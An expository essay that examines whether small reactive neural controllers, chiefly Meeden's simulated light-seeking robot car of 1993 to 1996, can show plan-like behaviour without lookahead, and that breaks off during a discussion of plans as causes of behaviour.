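# Plan-like behaviour in reactive neural controllers: can it arise without anticipation of the future?

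## What separates reacting from planning?

Plan-like behaviour looks to an observer as though it follows a plan. The agent heads for a goal, reaches it through several distinct steps, and resumes its course after an interruption. People usually explain such behaviour by supposing that the agent thought ahead. In the early 1990s, however, researchers began to train small neural networks that turned sensor readings into a robot's next movement and had no planning component. Some of these robots, at least in simulation, showed plan-like behaviour. How much foresight such behaviour needs has been disputed ever since, first in robotics and later for networks that play games or write text.

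*Emergent Control and Planning in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Meeden, McGraw and Blank, 1993) describes a software simulation of a toy-sized robot car, controlled by a small network, in a walled box with a light in one corner. The car turns to face the light and drives towards it, hits a wall on the way, backs off, then drives towards the light again. The path alone doesn't show what happened inside the network. The car might have worked out a route around the obstacle, or kept some trace of what it was doing before the collision. Or perhaps it kept no trace, and drove towards the light again because, once it was clear of the wall, its light sensors gave much the same readings as before and the same readings produced the same movement.

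### Controllers, networks and reward

A controller, or policy, maps an agent's inputs and any memory it has to its next action. Its primitive actions are the smallest movements it can choose between, such as a short move forward or a short move backward with the wheels turned left. A goal such as reaching the light is more abstract, because no single movement achieves it and many sequences of movements do. Some controllers have a goal unit, an extra input that indicates the current goal, such as seeking or avoiding the light.

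The networks in question are simple, and Meeden's doctoral thesis, *Towards Planning* (1994), explains them from the basics. In a feedforward network, sensor readings enter an input layer and pass through weighted connections to a hidden layer, then to an output layer that sets the motors. Training changes the weights. A recurrent network adds backward connections. In Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network, the hidden layer receives the new sensor readings and a copy of its own previous state. That state already reflected the one before it, so traces of older inputs can survive for some time. A variant by Michael Jordan copies back the output layer instead, which gives the network a memory of its past actions only.

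Nobody can write down the correct movement for every combination of sensor readings, but a trainer can usually tell a good outcome from a bad one. If the robot has just hit a wall, the trainer rewards any action that moves it away and punishes any action that keeps it there. To turn these rewards and punishments into weight changes, Meeden used a modified form of complementary reinforcement back-propagation, a method by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Each output unit produces a number between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a motor bit will be 1. Suppose the unit produces 0.8 and the bit is 1. After a reward, the algorithm uses 1 as the target, computes an error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and adjusts the weights to raise the output. After a punishment, it uses the opposite bit as the target, and the error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The opposite bit is only a guess, because a punishment doesn't show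 what would have been better, so Meeden set a lower learning rate for punishment than for reward.

This is an example of model-free training, in which the network learns from reward. It is not given a model of what its actions lead to, and no part of it is built to use one.

### The classical picture of planning

The older account of planning in artificial intelligence fits puzzles very well. Meeden illustrates it with Soar, a general problem-solving program, and the eight puzzle, a 3×3 board with eight numbered tiles and one empty square. Each arrangement of the tiles is a state, and the operators are the moves that change the state by sliding a neighbouring tile into the gap. A planner applies the available operators to an internal description of the initial board, then to the resulting states, until some branch reaches the goal arrangement. The operators along that branch are the plan,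 and execution starts only after the search has ended.

For this to work, the problem must have discrete states, a definite start and goal, and operators with exactly one result each. Meeden shows what goes wrong when a designer treats a light-seeking robot this way. Her imaginary robot has two light sensors that read from 0.0 to 1.0, short-range sonar at front and back that reads 1 near an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and four movements: forward, forward-left, forward-right and backward. A state is then a list such as (0.34, 0.26, 0, 1), meaning slightly more light on the left and an obstacle behind. Because light varies continuously, the designer has to divide the readings into bands (up to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.8, above 0.8), which loses information. The goal also covers several states. If success means that the two light readings add up to more than 1.6, then readings of 0.75 and 0.90 count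 as success, even though 0.75 is in the middle band.

The serious difficulty is with the operators, because friction varies, the sonar misfires, and the same movement from the same readings can leave the robot in different places. A plan of twenty movements would require twenty uncertain predictions, each depending on the one before.

Meeden takes this as a reason to start from reaction and let planning develop out of it. The argument is a good one against computing a full list of motor commands in advance, but it is weaker against looking ahead in general, since a robot can look a few moves ahead, act, read its sensors and look again. Meeden grants that search may remain workable if it stays shallow. She also describes Hero-Soar, a cup-collecting robot that searched over whole operations, such as approaching an object or picking up a cup, and determined the individual motor commands at run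 time.

### Four grades of anticipation

Anticipation is any use of information about what will happen later. Several kinds of controller can fall between a reflex and the eight-puzzle solver, and they differ in the information they have when choosing an action. Meeden's imaginary robot, with a wall just ahead of it and the light beyond, can illustrate four grades of controller.

Grade 1 is reaction to the current input. The robot backs up whenever its front sonar reads 1 and otherwise steers towards the brighter side. When it meets a wall, it backs up until the sonar reads 0, then heads for the light again. An observer sees the robot interrupt its approach and resume it, but the controller keeps no record of doing so. The robot can also get stuck, because the same readings will keep sending it at the same wall until noise or a change of angle breaks the loop.

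Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, argues that even agents without any internal state can solve relatively complex tasks, partly by exploiting what emerges from the interaction between robot and environment. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, gives a hand-written example in which ordered lists of rules control robots. The list for reaching a location has three rules: if at the location, do nothing; if facing it, move; otherwise, rotate. The robot continuously carries out the first rule whose condition holds. The programmer writes the list backwards from the goal, so that each action tends to bring about the condition of a rule higher up. If someone knocks the robot off course, a different rule applies. The programmer supplied the foresight when writing the list. (Nilsson's rules may also consult a stored model of the surroundings, in which case the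 program is no longer at grade 1.) Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*, call this implicit anticipation: design or evolution has shaped the control so well that the system appears to allow for the future, without any explicit knowledge of it.

Grade 2 adds memory, which holds information only about what has already happened. With a recurrent network, the robot can keep a trace of the wall for several steps after the sonar has gone back to 0, continue turning, and approach the light along a different line. Meeden quotes Randall Beer and John Gallagher, who held that the environment constantly pushes around an agent without internal state, whereas a network with state can respond differently to the same stimulus at different times. Memory also helps where places look alike, since many positions in a box give the same light readings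 but only some of them are close to a wall.

At grade 3 the controller uses stored predictions or values, which it has learned from past outcomes. The value of an action estimates how much reward tends to follow it, over later steps as well as the next one. After many runs the robot might hold a value of 0.2 for going forward in its present situation and 0.7 for going backward, so it goes backward. Although these values concern the future, the robot makes no new predictions when it decides. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) makes the same distinction between model-free methods, which cache responses from earlier experience, and methods that simulate possible futures when a decision is due.

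A stored prediction can be richer than a single value. The successor representation records, for each state s, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state s′ from there, with later visits counting for less. If M(s, s′) is that expected count and r(s′) is the reward in s′, the value of s is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · r(s′), summed over all s′.

If someone moves the light to another corner, a robot with plain stored values has to relearn them. A robot with a successor representation needs to learn only the new rewards, and one weighted sum then gives it new values, although these still assume its old habits of movement. If someone moves a wall instead, M itself is out of date. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) note in *Predictive representations* that engineers and neuroscientists have both applied the idea widely, and suggest that such representations may be building blocks of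 intelligence. With these representations, a robot can anticipate a good deal without any lookahead.

Lookahead, grade 4, means working out the consequences of possible actions at the time of decision. For this the robot needs a world model, which is information from which it can predict the results of its actions. It runs the model forward from its present position to predict what its sensors would read after a move forward or backward, and then after each further move. With four movements there are 16 sequences of two steps and just over a million of ten, so any real robot has to select which ones to simulate. The robot plans explicitly if it forms a representation of its future movements in this way and that representation determines what it does. Lookahead can also be more limited. Butz and colleagues describe agents that simulate only where their habitual behaviour would lead, rather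 than comparing several courses of action, and depart from habit when the simulation predicts something undesirable.

"Strictly reactive" applies only to grade 1. "Loosely reactive" applies to every controller that chooses without lookahead, which covers grades 1 to 3, and explicit planning is grade 4. The light-seeking networks that Meeden and colleagues trained for a simulated car in 1993 had 20 memory units and were trained partly to predict the next sensor readings. They were therefore reactive only in the loose sense. They were at least grade 2, and grade 3 if the predictions had any influence on the choice of movement. Even some of the networks without memory units in that study received the last motor settings as an input, which amounts to a memory of one step.

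"Planning" and "anticipation" also have broader meanings. McGill University's *Model-Based RL* (2026), a set of course slides based on Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, uses "planning" for any improvement of values or policy with a model, which may happen long before the decision. Riegler, in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, defends a "strong" anticipation that needs no predictive model and arises from how a system's building blocks constrain its behaviour. Even a grade 1 controller might anticipate in that sense.

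### Two separate questions

Meeden and colleagues called their simulated car's behaviour plan-like on three criteria, none of which mentions lookahead:

- Goal association: the controller links an abstract goal to a sequence of primitive actions spread over time.
- Hierarchical description: an observer can summarise the behaviour as a goal divided into phases, and the phases into actions.
- Strategy persistence: the controller reacts to an interruption, such as a wall, and then resumes its earlier course.

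Whether plan-like behaviour can arise below grade 4 is a question about what mechanisms can do, and one way to answer it is to build a controller. Showing such behaviour would not make the controller a planner. Meeden regards planning as closer to informed improvisation than to deliberation, but she also writes that success in planning depends on the ability to anticipate future outcomes.

Behaviour alone may not show whether an animal is reacting or planning. The zoologist Donald Griffin, whom Meeden quotes, accepted that nobody can observe planning directly in an animal but thought that behaviour often indicates how likely it is. One of his examples was an assassin bug that glues bits of termite nest to its body, catches a termite, sucks it dry, and dangles the empty skin in the nest opening to draw out the next one. An observer counted 31 termites eaten this way. Meeden concludes instead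 that if an insect can do this, elaborate behaviour may come from something much simpler than planning. The example can't settle the disagreement, because neither interpretation rests on evidence about what happens inside the bug.

The same problem appears more clearly in robots. One robot might rehearse with a world model overnight, store the resulting values, and act on them the next day without lookahead. Another might run its model at each step. Both may take the same path to the light, and Butz and colleagues say that such cases are often hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. The training history does not settle the grade either, because a network that learned only from reward, with no planner built in, might still have developed some form of lookahead in its internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines this possibility in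 agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one bad push can make the level unsolvable.

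## What did the robot experiments of 1993 to 1996 find?

We can't tell from a network's training history alone what kind of controller it has become, so the details of the early robot experiments matter. The networks were small, and their designers published the inputs, memory and training targets. These differed between reports, as did the tests, so the scores from 1993, 1994 and 1996 can't be compared directly.

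### The car, the light and the reward

The robot, carbot, was a toy car 6 inches wide and 9 inches long with a small control board. One motor drove it forward or backward and another steered. Three touch sensors at the front and one at the back detected walls only on contact. Two light sensors stood on stalks, each pointing 30 degrees to one side. The car moved about in a 2-by-4-foot box, called the "playpen", with a light in one corner. The box was too narrow for the car to drive in a full circle without touching a wall. According to Meeden, a straight move carried the car about 7 inches and a turning move changed its heading by about 24 degrees.

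Meeden and colleagues called the main task "light as food", because it was meant to simulate hunger. A goal unit in the input layer was positive while the car had to seek the light. Once the light readings reached a set maximum, the unit switched to negative, and the car had to avoid the light until the readings fell to a set minimum and the unit switched back. At every step, the car earned a reward if the sum of its two light readings had risen since the previous step in seek-mode, or fallen in avoid-mode. It was also punished for touching a wall or standing still. A network trained in this way doesn't have to discover that a move will be useful ten steps later, since the reward for each move depends on the immediate change in brightness.

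Running 5,000 steps took about two and a half hours on the real car and less than a minute in a simulator. The simulator added small random errors to the car's heading, position and light readings at every step. When the team moved trained networks between the simulator and the real car, they always did better on the real car, which the team attributed to the car's less regular noise. But the light-as-food experiments ran only in the simulator.

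### The training rule

The team trained the networks with complementary reinforcement back-propagation, applied to four motor outputs at once. If S is the vector of output probabilities and O the vector of bits that the algorithm draws from them and sends to the motors, the error that passes back through the network is

O − S after a reward,

(1 − O) − S after a punishment.

In the second formula, 1 − O is O with every bit flipped. The learning rate was 0.3 for rewards and 0.1 for punishments. The original algorithm used a ratio of ten to one, but the team found this unworkable because the car earned so many rewards just for moving.

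The opposite pattern is usually a sensible guess, since a car that has hit a wall while going forward should probably go backward. Meeden (1996), in *An incremental approach to developing intelligent neural network controllers for robots*, notes an exception for the second bit, which turns the drive motor on or off, because the opposite of driving is standing still, which is also punished. The networks soon developed a strong built-in tendency to keep that bit on, which avoided this problem.

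The rule judges only the latest move, and has no means of passing credit back to the moves that led up to it.

### What the 1993 networks had besides their sensors

Before the light task, Meeden and colleagues tried many versions of the network on a simpler task, in which the car only had to keep moving and avoid the walls. They trained 20 networks of each version for 5,000 steps and scored them on the last 2,000. The most common solution was to alternate indefinitely between one step forward and one step back. This gives a low punishment rate, but nobody would call it a plan, so the punishment rate doesn't measure how plan-like a behaviour is.

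Some versions had to predict the next sensor readings as well as set the motors. These networks received punishment on 13.75% of steps, compared with 21.88% for those that didn't predict. The difference was statistically significant when the team pooled the four versions it compared into two groups, with and without prediction, but not when it tested all four separately. Having networks reproduce their current inputs at the output didn't seem to help. The team concluded that a network makes poor use of its memory unless some part of its training depends on what comes next.

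More surprisingly, networks with up to 50 context units, which provide memory by holding a copy of the previous hidden layer, showed no statistically significant advantage over networks with none. This was because even the networks without context units received their own last motor settings as an input. These settings were the most useful input, ahead of touch and light.

For the light task, the team gave the controller 20 context units and the last motor settings, and had it predict the next six sensor readings and reproduce its current inputs. The controller was therefore reactive only in the loose sense.

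The network still fell far short of lookahead. Its prediction units and motor units were both in the output layer, and a single pass through the network set both. The motor outputs therefore didn't depend on a finished prediction, and the network had no way to predict the results of two different moves and compare them. Prediction could influence behaviour through the hidden layer, which training had shaped for both jobs. The 1993 experiments can't show which of the network's extra features the plan-like behaviour needed, because the team trained only this design on the light task.

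### Sixteen steps towards and away from the light

The light task was hard. Untrained networks were punished on 90.42% of steps. After 100,000 training steps, the average over 20 networks was still 50.71%. After 200,000, the average was 23.37% and the best network was at 17.78%.

The mix of mistakes also changed during training. Early on, 43% of one network's punishments came from errors in seeking the light and only 9% from errors in avoiding it. Avoiding the light is easier because many positions in the pen give a low reading and few give a high one. By the end, seeking errors accounted for 24% of punishments, avoiding errors for 19%, and wall contacts for 55%.

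All 20 networks arrived at the same basic strategies, which Meeden and colleagues illustrate with a run of 16 steps by one of them. It begins in avoid-mode:

- Steps 1 to 3: the car backs straight away from the light.
- Steps 4 to 8: it alternates between forward and backward turns until it faces away from the light. The reading reaches the minimum and the goal unit flips.
- Steps 9 to 13: it alternates between backward-right and forward-left moves until it faces the light.
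- Steps 14 to 16: it drives forward to the light.

The car moves before it turns when its goal is to avoid, but turns first when its goal is to seek.

The paper describes steps 4 to 8 inconsistently. In the text, the car alternates between forward-left and backward-right, but in the diagram of the strategy it alternates between backward-left and forward-right. Either pair turns the car as a driver would in a narrow street, but the two pairs turn it in opposite directions. If the text is correct, the network used the same turning manoeuvre for both goals and only the straight phases differed, whereas if the diagram is correct, it used a different turning manoeuvre for each goal. The division into phases is the same in both cases.

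The team also recorded the network's hidden layer over 5,000 steps and applied principal components analysis, which finds the few directions along which the activity of many units varies most. On a plot of two of these components, the 16 steps trace a path through distinct regions. The activity alternates between two compact regions while the car turns towards the light, and between two more spread-out regions while it turns away. The straight phases are also separate on the plot.

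So the phases an observer sees correspond to patterns of activity in the hidden layer. This is weaker evidence of internal organisation than it may seem, because the goal unit and the last motor settings feed into that layer. A hidden layer that did little more than copy its inputs would also separate seeking from avoiding, and jump between two states while the car alternated between two moves. Nobody tested whether altering this activity changed the behaviour, though researchers later ran such tests on much larger networks.

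### The three criteria in their original setting

From these runs, Meeden and colleagues called the behaviour plan-like in three respects, though the support for each differs. Their evidence for goal association was that trained networks turned a single positive or negative input into a series of moves lasting several steps. For hierarchical description, they drew a tree with "light as food" at the top, divided into avoiding and seeking. Each of these divides into a turning phase and a travelling phase, and each phase into one or two primitive actions.

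The evidence for strategy persistence is a described example in which the car backs away from a wall and then resumes its drive to the light. The team did not report how often the car resumed or failed to resume. They could have counted, since wall contacts caused more than half of the punishments in the late-stage network they described. They also did not test a network without memory in the same situation, which would have shown whether the car needed a memory of its approach to resume it.

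They also listed the ways in which the behaviour was not very plan-like in the traditional sense. The controllers didn't consistently anticipate and avoid punishment, they didn't try to economise on resources or find an optimal course, and their strategies were few and simple. They drew the modest conclusion that complex behaviour can arise from low-level interaction between an agent and its environment. Whether the three criteria are enough to show a plan is a separate question.

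### A smaller network without prediction

The 1996 article helps to separate the effects of the network's components, because it used a much simpler network. This network had seven inputs (four touch sensors, two light sensors and the goal unit), five hidden units and four motor outputs. Meeden left out the prediction units and the input for the last motor settings, but kept the recurrent connections, through which each hidden unit received the previous activity of all five. The network was still only loosely reactive, but its memory was small and it was not trained to predict.

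She trained ten such networks with the rule described above, and nine met her criterion of being punished on no more than 35% of steps. Five solved the task with semicircles, making a run of forward-left moves to seek the light and a run of backward-left moves to avoid it. The other four made one-point turns. To avoid the light, they went backward-left several times and then forward-right several times. To seek it, they went backward-right and then straight forward. The one-point turn has a goal, distinct phases and several actions within a phase, much like the behaviour seen in 1993. Multi-phase behaviour therefore didn't depend on training the network to predict.

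The semicircles look less impressive, and they show how much of the strategy came from the car's build. Its light sensors responded strongly only within a 60-degree range in front, so its heading mattered more than its position. One long curve was enough because it left the car facing away from the light, even if still fairly near it. Backing straight into the far corner would have left the car facing the light and registering too much of it.

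In the same article, Meeden compared this training with artificial evolution. In each generation, each of 50 networks controlled the car for 120 moves, divided into short runs from random starting points. Pairs of networks then competed, and a copy of the winner with randomly altered weights replaced the loser. Evolution ran for up to 2,500 generations, or 15 million moves. Gradient training, which changed the weights after every move, took at most 750,000 moves.

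She ran both methods under three conditions and tested the networks in two ways. One test measured the share of 300 consecutive moves that brought punishment. The other measured how many moves a network needed to reach its goal from 70 new starting situations, with a limit of 50 moves. Untrained networks were punished on about 93% of moves in the first test and took about 43 moves in the second.

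| Condition | Gradient-trained: moves with punishment | Gradient-trained: moves to goal | Evolved: moves with punishment | Evolved: moves to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal signal, light reward at every step | 24.18% | 13.35 | 33.29% | 13.61 |
| No goal signal | 49.04% | 26.95 | 45.52% | 24.71 |
| Goal signal, light reward only on success | 66.71% | 33.27 | 36.71% | 14.29 |

The averages make some of the groups look slightly better than they were, because she excluded a few networks that never reached a reasonable level. She left out one gradient-trained network and two evolved ones under the first condition, and two evolved ones under the last.

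With full information, the evolved networks reached the goal about as quickly as the others but usually by a different kind of strategy. Seven of the eight analysed used the same set of movements for both goals. Four of them made a two-point turn, with a few moves forward-right, a longer run backward-left, and a few more moves forward-right. In seek-mode this routine first took the car further from the light, and the readings rose only later. The same routine also served to avoid the light, so there is no reason to think that the network had worked out a detour, although an observer could easily read the initial retreat as accepting a small loss for a later gain. A wall also usually triggered the change of direction, although the change sometimes occurred without one. These networks reached abstract goals through phases but showed rather little of the link between a particular goal and a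 particular sequence that the first criterion describes.

### Removing the goal signal

In the condition without a goal signal, the goal unit stayed at zero while the task went on as before. The reward still followed the light during training, but testing had no reward either. The network could use only its sensors and recurrent memory to keep track of whether it should be seeking or avoiding.

Punishment for the gradient-trained networks roughly doubled, from 24.18% to 49.04%, and most of them showed no clear strategy. Three of the ten, however, had developed a hidden unit that behaved somewhat like a goal signal. In the one that Meeden plots, the unit stayed at its maximum most of the time and dropped sharply for a few steps just as the car completed a seek phase. It also dropped a few times when nothing had been completed. These three networks received punishment on 45.85% of moves, compared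 with 52.23% for the other seven, and needed about 20 moves to reach a goal instead of 30. (The overall figure of 49.04% is exactly halfway between the two group averages. Weighting them by three and seven networks would give 50.3%.)

The three networks show that a record of progress through a task can form in a network's memory without anyone putting it there. This record uses the past, since the unit marked a goal as the car was reaching it. The evidence is only correlational, because Meeden didn't disable the unit to test whether the network relied on it.

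Meeden's thesis contains an earlier, smaller version of the comparison, with similar results. She used five gradient-trained networks for each condition and tested them for 50 moves from each of 100 random situations. Punishment was 41.2% with a constant goal signal and 56.2% without one, and two of the five networks developed a goal-like unit.

The thesis also describes a much simpler robot, which performed worse with a constant goal signal than with none. It moved left or right along a line ten units long with the light in the middle, and its network had only two hidden units, so Meeden could trace exactly what they did. On average, networks were punished on 37.2% of moves when the goal signal was always present, 15.6% when there was no signal, and 11.3% when the signal lasted only one step after each change of goal.

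The problem arose when the robot overshot the light. A typical network had learned to go left to seek the light and right to avoid it, staying on one side of the line. Occasionally the robot took a large step across the light and did not register success. It continued left to the wall, where the touch sensor activated the hidden unit for moving right. After a few steps, the goal signal, still present, reactivated the unit for moving left, and the robot went back to the wall, repeating this cycle indefinitely. When the goal signal lasted only one step, nothing reactivated the unit for moving left, and the robot kept moving right until it reached the light.

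In a harder version, with random starting points and an unpredictable order of goals, a fifth of the networks with a constant signal found a way out of such loops. In the case Meeden traces, the hidden unit for moving right kept some activity after each contact with the wall, and after the third contact enough had built up to carry the robot all the way to the light. This short-term memory let the robot behave differently the third time it faced the same wall with the same goal, which a strictly reactive controller could not have done.

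In the car's larger world, by contrast, the constant signal helped gradient-trained networks, but the one-step signal gave worse results than no signal. Early in training, the car took so long to reach the light that the network had little chance to connect a brief signal with anything.

### Reward only at the end

The remaining 1996 condition restored the goal signal but withheld the step-by-step reward for following the light. The car was still punished for touching walls or standing still, but it received feedback about the light only when it completed a goal. This is closer to the situations people ordinarily associate with planning, where a series of moves has to produce a benefit later.

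None of the ten gradient-trained networks reached the criterion, even though Meeden raised the learning rate for rewards from 0.3 to 1.0. Rewards arrived on fewer than 1% of steps, and the training rule applied each reward only to the move immediately before it.

The evolved networks, which had always received their score at the end of a series of runs, did almost as well as before, with 36.71% punishment and 14.29 moves to the goal. Four of the eight networks analysed sought the light in two stages. They turned towards it by alternating backward-right and forward-left moves, then drove to it in a forward-left curve.

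Both kinds of network had the same architecture, and neither had lookahead. They differed in how credit for a result reached the weights. The evolved networks had a sort of foresight, but it came from selection over thousands of generations, not from lookahead when they acted. The 1993 result depended heavily on a trainer who rewarded each step in the right direction.

### Protoplans

In the last experiments of her thesis, Meeden asked whether a network that has learned to react contains something from which planning could develop. She reasoned that the hidden layer's recurrent connections might let it hold a summary of recent events. When the car reached a goal, that summary would reflect how the car had got there. She called the hidden-layer state at that moment a protoplan.

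For this work she replaced the simulated car's touch sensors with four sonar sensors, whose readings rose as the car approached a wall. The car could now steer away before a collision, and a single network used a variety of strategies, whereas earlier networks had mostly used one.

She trained a network with five hidden units, ran it for 1,000 moves, and saved the 67 hidden-layer states at which it reached a goal. A cluster analysis, which groups similar patterns together, mostly separated the seeking states from the avoiding states. Five seeking states were grouped with the avoiding ones, and in all five the car had finished with a backward-left move followed by a forward-right move, a combination it otherwise used only for avoiding. If these states had reflected only what the car sensed at the end, they would have been grouped with the other seeking states, so they evidently retained some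 information about the preceding moves.

Meeden tested whether this information was useful by passing it from one network to others. She collected 134 protoplans from the best of five networks trained with goals, which was punished on only 11% of its moves. For each protoplan, she saved the inputs from up to five steps before the goal. In one case the network began seeking the light at step 30 and reached it at step 35, so the inputs of steps 31 to 35 were all paired with the hidden state of step 35. She then trained a separate feedforward network, the protoplan memory, to produce each protoplan from any of the inputs paired with it.

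New networks without a goal unit then learned the light task from scratch. At every step, the protoplan memory received the current situation and returned five numbers, which the new network used as extra inputs. For comparison, Meeden trained five networks with sensors alone and five with sensors plus a goal unit. In tests after training, the networks with sensors alone received punishment on 57.0% of moves, those with a goal unit on 12.9%, and those with protoplans on 13.9%.

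Networks given protoplans thus did about as well as networks given goals, and far better than networks given neither. But retrieving a protoplan from the memory required the current goal, which Meeden supplied from the simulator's internal record because the new networks had no goal unit. The scores could therefore be similar because the protoplan conveyed the goal in another form.

Her evidence that a protoplan carried more than the goal was that networks with protoplans learned faster. They needed 80,800 steps on average to bring punishment below 35% for good, while those with goals needed 114,600. With five networks in each group, the difference wasn't statistically significant. It became significant when she dropped one slow protoplan network as an outlier, which lowered that group's average to 69,000. The dropped network must have taken about 128,000 steps, which is only somewhat slower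 than the average for goals. With so few networks, a result that depends on leaving one out is only suggestive. The protoplan networks also had five extra inputs and the goal networks had one, and she didn't test a version with the goal spread over five units.

Similarities between the networks suggest the same conclusion, though the numbers are again small. The network that produced the protoplans moved in semicircles, forward-left to seek and backward-left to avoid. None of the other four networks trained with goals relied on semicircles. Of the five networks trained with protoplans, three adopted the producing network's way of seeking, and two of those three also adopted its way of avoiding.

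The protoplan memory was a feedforward network, so its output depended only on the current sensor readings and goal, and it gave the new network no record of what the new car had been doing. But it had learned to connect a present situation with the internal state in which an expert network had finished up to four steps later. In effect, it returned a stored prediction, the average outcome of similar past situations. This is a form of anticipation without lookahead, since nothing worked through the consequences of alternative moves. Meeden described the guidance as indirect, in that it specified no action and mainly indicated when to change from one kind of movement to another.

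### What happened when she disturbed them

Meeden then tested whether a trained network used its protoplan inputs. She chose one of the two networks whose strategies most resembled the original. When this network approached the light from the far end of the pen, moving only forward-left would have run it into a wall, so it zigzagged towards the light by alternating forward-left and forward-right moves. During the zigzag, one protoplan unit fluctuated between about 0.6 and 0.4, falling with each forward-right move and rising with each forward-left move.

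She held that unit steady for five steps and left everything else as it was. In the original run the car had zigzagged forward, going right, left, right, left, right. With the unit held steady, the zigzag disappeared and the car made no forward-right moves. It went forward-left and, when that brought it near the wall, backed off to the right. The same thing happened when she repeated the test at other points where the unit fluctuated. This is the strongest evidence in the carbot work about what goes on during a plan-like sequence, because it shows cause and effect, whereas the earlier plots had shown only correlation. However, she altered an input to the new network, not a state the network had produced itself. Her thesis only proposed an architecture in which a controller would store and reuse its own protoplans.

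Light avoidance was much less sensitive to changes in the protoplan. This network normally backed away in a curve, made a forward-right move if it came near a wall, and then resumed the curve, another instance of strategy persistence. Two protoplan units rose and fell in time with these changes. Raising both to 0.7 or lowering both to 0.5 made no difference, but when Meeden lowered them to 0.1, a series of forward-right moves replaced the backward-left ones. She argued that the move away from a wall is essentially a reaction, because a single high sonar reading is enough to trigger it and the protoplan merely confirms it. The zigzag has no such simple trigger in the sensor readings, and the network depended on the protoplan to time it.

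## Do the three criteria show a plan, or only an observer's description?

In Meeden's last experiments, a single high sonar reading was enough to make the car back away from a wall. Perhaps the light readings can similarly trigger its return, with no memory of what the car was doing before. This possibility raises a doubt about the criterion of strategy persistence. The hypothetical example below shows that a controller without memory can satisfy all three criteria.

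### Five rules and no memory

Imagine a car much like carbot on an open floor, with one light and one short wall. It has touch sensors at the front and back, and two light sensors that point outwards to the left and right. Someone outside the car sets a goal signal to "seek", and changes it to "avoid" once the two light readings add up to more than 1.3. At every step, the controller carries out the first of these rules whose condition holds:

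1. Front touch is on: go backward with the wheels turned left, which swings the nose to the right.
2. Back touch is on: go forward.
3. The goal is avoid: go backward.
4. The goal is seek, and one light reading exceeds the other by more than 0.15: go forward, turning towards the brighter side.
5. Otherwise: go forward.

This controller is strictly reactive and keeps no record of its last movement. The readings below come from a simple geometric model that uses carbot's 7-inch moves and 24-degree turns. In the model, a light reading falls as the light gets farther from the sensor and as the angle between them increases.

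| Step | Goal | Front touch | Left light | Right light | Rule | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seek | 0 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 4 | forward-right |
| 2 | seek | 0 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 4 | forward-right |
| 3 | seek | 0 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 5 | forward |
| 4 | seek | 1 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 1 | backward-left |
| 5 | seek | 0 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 5 | forward |
| 6 | seek | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 5 | forward |
| 7 | seek | 0 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 4 | forward-left |
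| 8 | seek | 0 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 5 | forward |
| 9 | avoid | 0 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 3 | backward |

The car turns towards the light and drives towards it until the left corner of its bumper hits the end of the wall. It reverses with its nose swinging right, drives past the end of the wall, straightens up and reaches the light.

An observer could judge that the run meets all three criteria. One abstract signal, seek, leads to eight movements spread over time, and the other signal leads to different ones, so there is goal association. The run can be described as a simple hierarchy, in which reaching the light divides into turning towards it and travelling to it, and each phase divides into primitive actions. The car also resumed driving towards the light after the wall interrupted it, which is strategy persistence.

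A network could learn five rules like these, and after training it would drive the same path. Meeden and colleagues wrote of controllers that had learned to associate goals with sequences, whereas a programmer wrote these rules, but that difference concerns where the association came from.

Their description of persistence has a more serious problem. They wrote that carbot "suspends its current task" at the wall and then returns to it. The five-rule controller has no task to suspend. At step 5 it has no record of the wall, and it goes forward because nothing is touching the bumper and the light is still roughly ahead, the car having moved only a few inches. The goal is still seek because someone outside has left the signal on. The signal and the position of the light fully account for the car's persistence. Carbot's goal unit also stayed positive through every wall contact.

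A controller can therefore meet the three criteria without planning explicitly, or even having a memory. Carbot's network did have a memory, but the 1993 wall example doesn't show that the car used it to resume its course. The five-rule car is plan-like in the sense Meeden and colleagues intended.

### Changing the situation

A planner that has a map of the floor, stores its goal, and simulates possible routes before it moves might drive the same nine steps as the five-rule controller. Three changes to the situation could distinguish the two, though only one of them has much to do with lookahead.

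Suppose someone switches the goal signal off just after the car backs away from the wall. The controller still goes forward at steps 5 and 6, because rule 5 doesn't depend on the signal. At step 7 it should turn left, but rule 4 no longer applies, so it drives straight on and misses the light by about eight inches. The planner has its goal stored, so it makes the turn. A recurrent network without lookahead might also make the turn, such as the three of Meeden's networks that developed something like their own goal signal. A planner that read its goal from the signal at every step would miss the turn, as the five rules do. Switching off the signal therefore tests whether a controller stores its goal.

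If someone moves the light to one side, the controller turns towards its new position at once. A planner that carries out a fixed list of movements will drive to the old position, while one that keeps sensing and replanning will also turn. The controller does worse only if the light ends up behind it, because both readings are then close to zero, so their difference is below 0.15 and rule 5 drives the car further away.

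The third change is a U-shaped wall, open towards the car, with the light beyond the closed end. The controller drives in, meets the closed end head-on and backs up with its wheels turned left. The light is now well to its left, so it follows rule 4 and drives forward with its wheels still turned left, along the same arc to the same spot. Without noise, it will repeat these two moves forever. The planner simulates both routes, backs out of the U although the light gets dimmer, and drives around the wall. Even here, its success depends on having the map. A planner that didn't know about the wall would have to discover it first, and a controller with some memory or a rule for following walls might escape without looking ahead.

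### Plans as causes of behaviour

Many psychologists and computer scientists nevertheless took structured behaviour as a sign of a plan with the same structure. The classic statement of this view is *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. Agre (1988) recounts in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* that the three were rejecting an extreme form of behaviourism, which held that organised activity consists of isolated responses to isolated stimuli. They defined a Plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism that can control the order" of a sequence of operations, and thought it essentially the same as a computer program.

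Their best argument is that a program with subroutines explains why movements come in phases that all serve one end, while a set of separate reflexes does not. Such a program also explains why people can describe an action in a single phrase or in great detail, since each description corresponds to a level of the program.

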